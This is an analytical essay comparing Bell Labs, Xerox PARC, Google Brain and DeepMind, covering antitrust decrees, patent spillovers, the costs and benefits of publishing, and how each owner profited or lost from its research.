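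The consent decree, a court-approved settlement without a trial verdict, followed in January 1956. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired patents in the United States. It could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. AT&T also had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications. It kept Western Electric, and in 1959 a congressional subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" as a way of restoring competition.

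Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to study what happens when a dominant company loses control of its patents. They took 4,533 Bell patents published before the suit, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched these to 70,180 patents of other companies by year of publication, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. For each group, they counted the citations from companies other than the patent's owner.

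| Citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 |

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, and the comparison group's citation rate fell by 0.064. If Bell's rate had fallen by the same amount, it would have been 0.115 in the later period. It was 0.135, or 17 per cent higher. The gap opened in 1955, a year before the decree, but by then AT&T had made its offer and newspapers had reported on the talks.

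The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the decree. Their citation rates tracked each other closely until 1954. Watzinger and colleagues also checked General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had the right to use Bell's patents and so gained nothing from the decree. These companies did not cite Bell's patents more often after it, which makes it unlikely that Bell's technologies had simply become more fashionable.

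The size of the effect is less certain. The margin of error around the 17 per cent estimate runs from about 7 to 28 per cent, and an earlier paper on the same question, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated the rise at 7 per cent.

Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. They probably gained the most because Bell had preferred to trade licences with companies that had patents to offer, and start-ups had few or none.

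The decree had the least effect in telephone equipment, the industry it was meant to open up. About 42 per cent of Bell's patents were in this field, and Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on invention there. Free patents were of little use to other telephone makers because the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to the network. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the later version of the study, also found no increase in telephone equipment, but found a lasting increase in other industries.

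Losing the income from its patents hardly affected Bell's research. The laboratory kept growing, and it filed about as many patents as one would expect from other companies' growth. This makes sense because callers were paying for the research, and licence fees never had. However, a larger share of Bell's patents now concerned communications, since AT&T could no longer sell anything else.

In 1997 Teece and Peter Grindley called AT&T's licensing policy "one of the most unheralded contributions to economic development" and thought it might have created more wealth than the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. Nobody can really measure that, but AT&T was most generous in the years when it was most profitable, largely because the government insisted on both.

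### Unix

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix at Bell Labs in 1969, after the company pulled out of a larger project to build an operating system, the software that manages a computer and runs its other programs. Unix was small and neat, and by the mid-1970s outsiders were asking for copies.

AT&T's lawyers took the decree to mean that the company could not enter the software business, so AT&T licensed Unix without advertising it, supporting it or promising to fix its faults. Universities paid little more than the cost of the tape, and companies paid about $20,000. The licence included the source code, which programmers could change. Without support from AT&T, users helped one another, and the University of California at Berkeley soon distributed its own improved version.

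The 1984 break-up ended the restriction, and AT&T tried to sell computers and turn Unix into a proper business. It did badly at both, and in 1993 it sold Unix to the software company Novell for a little over $300 million. By then Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, had written Linux, a free system that works like Unix without using its code. Linux now runs on every Android phone and in most data centres, including Google's. Apple's operating systems descend partly from the Berkeley version of Unix.

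It is hard to say what AT&T lost. It used Unix widely inside the telephone business, which recovered part of the cost of the work. If AT&T had been free to sell Unix in 1975, it would probably have charged more and kept the code secret, and fewer people would have learned, copied or wanted it.

### After the break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, on much the same grounds as in 1949. Physics Today reported that Bell executives were worried about what would happen to the laboratory. AT&T settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its operating companies became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance service and Bell Labs, but about 7,000 of the laboratory's staff moved to other organisations.

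The operating companies no longer paid AT&T for research, and they could now buy equipment anywhere. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

Bell Labs kept making important discoveries in the first few years after the break-up. Steven Chu's cooling of atoms with laser light, in 1985, and Arthur Ashkin's optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects in a laser beam, in 1986, both came out of the lab and later earned Nobel Prizes. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) gives the popular account that the discoveries ended when the funding did, which is too simple for at least those years. But Chu and Ashkin had joined when AT&T was still a monopoly, so their work is weak evidence that the new conditions were good for science.

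Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on the whole industry by comparing telecommunications technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patents by American inventors rose by 19 per cent in the first group relative to the second, or about 1,065 a year, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. Bell's own patenting fell by 24 per cent, or about 107 a year, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

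Patent counts are a poor measure of what was lost with a laboratory that might have produced another transistor or another theorem. They are better evidence of how much the telephone monopoly had held back innovation, since other companies had plenty of ideas about telephones but few could sell them before 1984.

Bell Labs changed more in the 1990s than in the 1980s. AT&T split into separate business units in 1989, and in 1996 it spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies. Most of Bell Labs went with Lucent, and about a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T.

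MIT Technology Review's 1998 article argues that the laboratory had recovered by moving closer to products. Managers had cut back on robotics and on areas of physics such as superconductivity, and expanded software and networking. This changed the balance between the physical sciences and software and networking from 80 to 20 to about equal. About half the researchers worked to deadlines on projects shared with a business unit. The most promising projects got three times the usual staff, with the aim of halving the normal three years from idea to market. Lucent had also invested in nine start-ups based on inventions it did not want to sell itself.

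Some long-range research continued at Bell Labs, where a physics group of about 140 people spent nearly half its effort on questions unlikely to have any use for 20 years. One member, Alan Gelperin, studied how slugs remember smells and used what he learned to help build an electronic nose that could tell broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout. Between 1990 and 1997, other scientists cited Bell Labs' papers in the physical sciences nearly 19,000 times, compared with 13,020 times for IBM's.

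Many of the laboratory's scientists disagreed. So many left for the University of California at Santa Barbara that their former colleagues called the university "Bell Labs West". Charles Townes, a former Bell researcher who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, thought the changes were probably unavoidable but called them "a great loss for the country".

The case for recovery depended heavily on Lucent, whose shares had risen 430 per cent in a little over two years. They peaked at about $84 at the end of 1999 and fell below $1 in 2002. Bell Labs lost money and people, especially in the physical sciences, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Bell Telephone Laboratories*. Also in 2002, an inquiry found that Jan Hendrik Schön, one of the laboratory's star physicists, had made up data in a series of celebrated papers. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel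 in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company ten years later. Thompson, in *Bell Labs*, counts three companies that inherited parts of the old laboratory and says its golden age is over.

Lucent would have crashed whatever its researchers did, since most of the telecommunications industry crashed too. Moving research closer to products may have been sensible, but it made the laboratory depend on one company's sales in a way the old Bell Labs never had.

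### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Like AT&T, Xerox depended on a near-monopoly, in its case in plain-paper copiers, and had to open its patents. Under a 1975 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, it licensed its copier technology to competitors.

In 1973 PARC's researchers built the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and a screen that could show a page as it would look in print. They later gave it overlapping windows. Also in 1973, Robert Metcalfe began work on Ethernet, a way of connecting many computers with one cable. Xerox made perhaps 2,000 Altos and used most of them itself.

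Its commercial version, the Star, came out in 1981 at $16,595 per workstation, and an office also needed a network and a shared printer. That August IBM launched its Personal Computer at $1,565. The Star was a much better machine, but few offices thought it was worth ten times the price, and Xerox sold only about 25,000. Apple used the same ideas in the Macintosh, which it sold from 1984 for $2,495.

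Xerox gained from PARC's work, even in its dealings with Apple, although this history led to the popular claim that it invented the modern computer and gained nothing from it. Steve Jobs saw PARC's work in December 1979 as part of a deal that let Xerox buy 100,000 Apple shares for about $1 million. When Apple went public a year later, the shares were worth $17.6 million.

Xerox did profit from PARC's work on the laser printer. Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's older laboratory in New York State, had the idea of using a laser to draw a page directly on a copier's drum, so that a copier could print from a computer without a paper original. His managers were not interested. He moved to PARC in 1971 and had a working printer within about a year. In 1977 Xerox launched the 9700, which printed two pages a second and sold to banks, insurers and others with many bills and statements to print.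 Laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars to Xerox and, by most accounts, paid for PARC many times over.

Xerox succeeded with the printer and failed with the computer largely for the reasons Teece would give. A laser printer is mostly a copier, and Xerox already had the drums, toner, factories, repair staff and customers. It had no equivalents for personal computers, and its sales staff knew how to sell copiers. Even in printers, Xerox did best where it was already strong, and Hewlett-Packard, using a mechanism made by Canon, took the market for small desktop laser printers from 1984.

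Henry Chesbrough, a business-school researcher, traced 35 companies that spun out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998 to develop technologies Xerox had let go. The combined market value of those that later went public was about twice that of Xerox.

A few of the 35 companies account for most of the total. One is 3Com, which Metcalfe founded to sell Ethernet equipment. Another is Adobe, which John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded when Xerox would not release their language for describing printed pages. Most of the 35 had little success. Xerox's shares also collapsed around 2000, which made the comparison look worse for the company.

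Chesbrough does not think Xerox could have made the same money by keeping the companies. In many cases it had already stopped funding the work, and the technologies became valuable only after their new owners found a different way to sell them. For example, Xerox wanted Ethernet to connect its own expensive office machines, while 3Com made its money by connecting cheap IBM machines.

Xerox gave PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute a few miles away, in 2023.

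## How the laboratories compare in conditions, output and returns

The laser printer repaid the cost of PARC long before Xerox gave the laboratory away. Nobody can show from DeepMind's accounts that its work has repaid its cost. The table compares PARC, DeepMind, Google Brain, Bell Labs and the merged Google DeepMind. "Years to profit" is the time before the owner earned or saved a lot of money from the work. This column is the least precise because neither AT&T nor Google published how much individual inventions earned.

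| Laboratory | Source of money | Distance from products | Freedom to publish | Main outputs | Who profited | Years to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, 2011–2023 | Search advertising | Small | High | Neural speech recognition and translation, TensorFlow, the transformer (with Google Research) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia | 1 to 2 for speech, just over 2 for the transformer |
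| DeepMind, 2010–2023 | Investors, then Alphabet | Large, apart from a small applied group | High | Atari program, AlphaGo, WaveNet, AlphaFold | Google (synthetic speech), outside biologists | Unclear; a profit on paper after 10 |
| Google DeepMind, since 2023 | Advertising, cloud computing, new shares | Very small | Restricted by 2025 | Gemini, AlphaFold 3 | Google, mainly through Cloud | 2 to 3 |
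| Bell Labs, 1925–1984 | Telephone bills | Small for most staff, large for a few | High, with patents open to licensees | Transistor, information theory, Unix | AT&T, its callers, Sony, Texas Instruments, Intel | About 15 for the transistor in telephone lines |
| Xerox PARC, 1970–2002 | Copiers | Small for the printer, large for the computer | Fairly high | Alto, Ethernet, laser printer | Xerox (printer), Apple, 3Com, Adobe | 6 for the printer, never for the computer |

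The laboratories' owners profited soonest from inventions that improved products they already sold, such as copiers and phones with voice search. This explains a good deal about profit but very little about where the inventions came from. People usually credit the inventions to secure monopoly income, computing power and data, free and mixed teams, or luck. They also tend to remember the successes and forget the failures, so the failures are a better test of these explanations.

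### Secure monopoly income

AT&T, Xerox and Google each had a near-monopoly when their laboratories did their best-known work. In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among American companies between 1945 and 1980, when the leaders in research were more likely to have market power. The leaders also benefited from government contracts, so public money, rather than monopoly profits, may have made some of their long-term research possible. Bell Labs did about a thousand military projects during the Second World War.

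American Bell does not fit this explanation well. It held the telephone patents in 1885, when the head of its patent department wrote that employing professional inventors would never pay. Monopoly income also paid for Loon and Glass at Google X and for the Xerox Star.

Laboratories without such income also did good work. DeepMind wrote its Atari program when it had almost no revenue, and a university group in Montreal developed the attention mechanism. OpenAI built GPT-3 without a monopoly, though Microsoft, which paid for much of it, had very secure income. Secure income let AT&T and Google wait longer than most companies could for research to produce results, but it does little to explain why some of that research succeeded.

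### Computing power and data

In 2011 Google had far more computers and data than any university, and it needed them for voice search, Translate and AlphaGo. But a Stanford group repeated the cat experiment on three servers within about a year, AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, and a single machine could have run the transformer's published translation experiments. Shannon's work at Bell Labs needed even less equipment. Google had more computing power than OpenAI in 2022, but OpenAI released a popular chatbot first.

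The explanation has become much stronger since then. Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed measured the change in a 2023 *Science* paper, which Eastwood describes in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. They tracked the inputs to AI research (staff, computing power and data) and its outputs (papers, large models and the best scores on standard tests).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
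|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates from North American universities going to companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best scores on 20 tests held by companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021 the companies' image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as the universities'. The three researchers used the number of parameters as a stand-in for computing power, which is convenient but crude, since the cat network had about 16 times as many parameters as AlexNet and was a less useful design.

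One of their comparisons, which Eastwood repeats, looks wrong. They say that American civilian agencies set aside $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, the same sum that Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind's accounts show expenses of £717 million for 2019, a little over $900 million, which is still a lot for one company to spend on one laboratory. The $1.5 billion is probably the £1.1 billion of debt that Google waived, which had built up over several years.

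The companies' lead was still about as large in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models that year, of which companies made 87 alone, universities made one alone, and the two made five together. Google has produced 191 since 2014, more than twice as many as second-placed Meta, although OpenAI made 19 in 2025 to Google's 12. The counts come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or citations. A cheap university model with a good idea could easily miss the list.

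Computing power therefore does not explain the discoveries up to 2017 well, although it is a good explanation of who can now build a leading model.

### Free and mixed teams

Nobody assigned the transformer to its eight authors, who came from different parts of Google and from a university. A theorist and an experimenter made the first transistor, and engineers worked with biologists on AlphaFold. Researchers like this explanation best, which is a reason to be a little careful with it.

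PARC had free and talented people from several fields, and Xerox still failed with the personal computer. That failure counts more against the idea that freedom leads to profit than against the idea that it leads to invention. Facebook's researchers are harder to reconcile with the second idea, since they were evidently free too and stopped just short of the transformer.

Several of the biggest successes also depended on someone ruling out other options. Macduff Hughes stopped all work on Google's old translation system, DeepMind kept a team on proteins for four years, and OpenAI put its money into one line of ever larger models. By contrast, Brain gave each researcher a share of the processors, and Google's two laboratories built separate language models, one of them without using what the other laboratory had just learned. Google DeepMind has since had the world's best model twice, with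 less freedom than Brain allowed. Freedom seems to help most while nobody knows what to try, and much less once the job is to build a system at full size.

*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) provides some statistical evidence on mixing company and university researchers, based on 164,516 papers that 1,522 listed American companies published between 1990 and 2012. When outsiders built on a paper, its company authors were more likely to go on to a patent if the company had done the work alone than if academics had been co-authors. Shvadron suggests that this is because temporary partnerships leave less skill inside the company. The transformer team was mixed in a different way, because nearly all its members were on Google's payroll.

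### Luck and selective memory

Illia Polosukhin had time to work on the transformer because he was leaving Google, and Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing a conversation. People later remember such chance events as more orderly than they were. The record of successes also leaves out a lot of work. In 1934 AT&T was using fewer than half of the patents it owned or controlled, and X does not announce everything it tries. Comparing Bell Labs with Google therefore starts with a biased sample, since both laboratories are famous because they succeeded.

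A rough calculation shows how often luck alone could make a laboratory look exceptional. Suppose 100 similar laboratories make great discoveries at random, at an average of 0.1 each per decade. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events happen, the chance that a given laboratory makes three or more in a decade is about 0.00015. The expected number of such laboratories among the hundred is 0.015, so there would probably be none. If the average is 0.5, the chance rises to 0.014, and one or two of the hundred would be expected to make three or more.

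Google's groups produced the transformer, AlphaGo and AlphaFold within five years. It is hard to judge whether luck could explain this without knowing how common such discoveries are, and nobody has a list of the laboratories that made none. Size also affects the comparison. Bell Labs employed one in a hundred American scientists and engineers in 1950, so it would be expected to make more than an average share of discoveries.

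AlphaFold is the best evidence that the results were not pure luck. DeepMind won a blind contest, rebuilt its system from scratch, and won the next contest by a much wider margin.

### Why prizes, papers and patents mislead

Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs* puts Bell Labs' mid-century peak at about 503 patents a year and calls its output per researcher unmatched by any modern institute. The number is plausible, but the comparison isn't much use. In 1956 Bell's 7,820 patents made up 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. Patents then lasted 17 years, so the patent office must have granted about 35,000 a year across every field. In 2025 it granted more than 32,000 in the class that covers neural networks alone. Patent counts also depend on a company's legal habits, and would rank OpenAI, which owns few patents, as a minor laboratory.

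Paper counts have similar problems. Google's annual count rose more than twentyfold between 2003 and 2011, partly because Google grew. DeepMind later held papers back while its models improved, so the count can fall as the work gets better. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that AI papers with a company author receive about twice as many citations as those without. The difference could come from better research, better-known names, or free software that other researchers then have to cite.

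Prizes go to individuals, often long after the work and sometimes after they have changed employers. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, after ten years at Google, for work he had done at universities in the 1980s. Steven Chu's prize came 12 years after his experiment at Bell Labs. There is no Nobel Prize for computing, so counting Nobel Prizes leaves out most of what Google Brain did.

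A fairer method is to compare each output only with others of the same age and field, as Watzinger and colleagues did when they matched Bell's patents with similar ones. Blind contests are better still, where they exist. Comparisons should also include costs paid by others, such as the billions that taxpayers spent on the protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

The most revealing measure may be lead time, or how long the world would have waited for something as good from someone else. Stanford needed about a year to match the cat network, and a university group needed about seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2. In June 2016 Baidu published translation scores that Google had reached only about three months earlier and had not yet published. Facebook published its network without recurrence a month before the transformer, with somewhat lower scores. The Stanford and protein groups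 knew how the original worked, so their times reflect copying as much as independent discovery and understate what the first laboratory contributed. Even so, all four cases suggest that Google's leads were short.

### How the value escaped

AT&T shared the transistor with other companies because the government was suing the company. It licensed its patents and taught the licensees how to use them, and the 1956 decree then made the existing patents free to license.

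At Xerox the knowledge left with the staff, who mostly took projects that Xerox had stopped funding.

Google's loss began when it published "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017. OpenAI published the first GPT model in 2018 without employing any of the transformer's eight authors. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on that model, had left Google before the transformer existed. The departures that hurt Google most, including Shazeer's, came years later.

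In each case an outsider took roughly five years to turn the knowledge into a famous product. Sony's pocket radio came out five years after Bell's 1952 symposium, the Macintosh four years after Steve Jobs visited PARC, and ChatGPT a little over five years after the transformer paper. The similar timing is probably a coincidence, and three hand-picked cases can't establish a rule.

Each owner got some return on its research. AT&T had a cheaper network, Xerox bought Apple shares that rose more than seventeenfold, and Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it. But a court could force AT&T to open its patents, and Xerox could have kept its people only by funding work it did not believe in. Of the three, only Google could have kept its discovery to itself simply by not publishing it.

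### What publishing costs a company, and what it earns

In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) tried to measure the cost. They collected 800,000 papers published by listed American companies from 1980 to 2015 and checked which patents cited them. If a company's own patent cited its paper, they took this to mean the company had used its own research. They counted citations in other companies' patents as spillovers, and gave these more weight when the two companies sold similar products.

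Companies published more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it. For the average company, each additional citation by a rival was associated with about 0.1 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation by the company itself with about 0.3 more. Companies' stock-market value also rose with their own use of the research and fell with rivals' use.

A promising subject attracts both a company and its rivals, which could hide the harm from rivals using the company's research. Arora and colleagues therefore used research tax credits, which differ between American states and so make inventing cheaper for some rivals than for others, however promising the subject. The estimated drop then roughly doubled, to about 0.2 papers for each citation by a rival, so two uses by the company itself roughly offset three by rivals. They do not claim to have proved cause and effect,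 and their sample includes only manufacturers, not search companies like Google.

Rivals have become better at using such research. In 1990 a company's science was about as likely to be cited in its rivals' patents as in its own, according to the American Economic Association, and by 2015 it was twice as likely to be cited in its rivals'. Over roughly the same decades research shrank as a share of corporate research and development, though the fall stopped around 2008. Universities may have contributed to the decline. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that companies benefit from university-trained scientists but do less research of their own when they could use university inventions instead.

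Shvadron measured what companies earn from publishing, including from academics who develop their ideas for free. In 1986 two IBM researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. IBM cited their paper in 16 of its own patents, which Shvadron values at $146 million. More than 6,000 outside papers also built on it, and another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, cited those papers or work that followed them. This is the most favourable example, and across the whole sample, companies' patents cited 7 per cent of their papers directly and another 33 per cent through outsiders' work.

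Good papers attract both follow-on research and investment, so Shvadron needed a source of attention unrelated to quality. Before readers moved online, they were more likely to notice a paper if it appeared in the same journal issue as one by a famous scientist, and editors assembled issues more or less by chance. Shvadron compared papers that had appeared alongside a famous scientist's work with papers in the same journal and year that had not. Shvadron estimated that doubling the outside research that builds on a paper raises the chance that its authors publish again for the company from 50 to about 59 per cent, the chance that they are still publishing there ten years later from 25 to about 33 per cent, and the chance of a patent five or more years later from 30 to 37 per cent.

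I would not lean hard on the exact numbers.

A simple comparison of papers, without the lucky neighbours, gives an effect about fifteen times smaller. The data end in 2012, before language models and in an age of printed journals. The direction of the effect is still interesting, because managers usually fear that publishing will help their staff leave.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues counted rivals' patents and Shvadron counted everyone's papers. A company benefits from publishing when academics extend its work, but loses money when competitors sell it first. Shvadron found larger benefits in new fields and for companies that held related patents. In 2017 Google was working in a new field and had patents and plenty of complementary assets. By 2025 the field was crowded with well-funded competitors, so the tighter publication rules were a predictable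 response, though DeepMind's blocking of unflattering results went further than competition would explain.

### Whether openness cost Google its lead

Google published the transformer, and within a year a small laboratory used it to start a line of models that led to ChatGPT. Google's managers appear to have concluded that publishing such work helps competitors, since one of their researchers could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now.

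Defenders of openness reply that without it Google would not have employed the transformer researchers. Earlier research that Shvadron cites found that scientists accept lower pay in return for the right to publish. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a large movement towards the top technology companies between 2005 and 2020. Publishing a paper at an AI conference predicted a move to one of those companies more strongly than a move to a university. So the companies were hiring people who published, though that does not prove those people would have turned down a secretive employer. Jakob Uszkoreit, who started the transformer project, said he stayed at Google for its computers.

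Publishing also helped Google to judge its staff. A researcher whom Google had laid off from Brain in January 2023 wrote in Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) that promotion had for some time depended partly on outside recognition, because the company's panels had trouble assessing research.

The reply is right about recruitment in general but weaker as a defence of publishing this one paper. Google could have kept publishing most of its work while holding back the transformer. With Facebook so close behind, this would have gained it a year or two at most, and the delay would have helped only if Google had used it. Google had a chatbot by January 2020 and kept it from the public for three years. Openness gave OpenAI its starting point, but Google lost its lead mainly because of what it did not build or release afterwards.

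### Whether monopoly profits buy public science

Bell Labs and Google are the usual evidence that a monopoly can be good for science. The alternative, now common, is for universities, start-ups and large companies to divide the work. Arora and colleagues give the example of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the basic science, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed the technology, and Pfizer handled testing and production. This arrangement has not worked perfectly. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that inventors now make less use of novel science in their patents, and that the drop was associated with large companies' withdrawal from research.

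Customers pay for a monopolist's science, however, and they may pay much more than it costs. If the lack of competition had raised telephone bills by 5 per cent in 1974, callers would have paid about $7 billion extra in 2020 dollars, roughly twice the Bell System's research and development budget. Nobody knows the true figure, since regulators held prices down, but even a small overcharge would have made it cheaper to fund the same research through taxes. The rise in telecommunications patents after the break-up suggests that the monopoly also shut out other people's ideas. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* raises the same worry about today's AI companies, whose control of the best models could reduce competition in research.

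Ilan Gur, then the head of Britain's research agency ARIA, thinks the question is out of date because so many rich organisations now compete for researchers that no single laboratory can dominate as Bell's did. Noahpinion, which reports Gur's view, mostly agrees but suggests one exception, a national electricity company with capped profits and a laboratory for energy research, with that research written into its charter.

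The most important difference between AT&T and Google is in their legal obligations. A consent decree required AT&T to keep its patents open, but no one could oblige Google to publish its research. A court found in 2024 that Google still had a monopoly in search, and its advertising income continued. Within a year, though, DeepMind was holding back papers because Google now faced serious competitors in AI.
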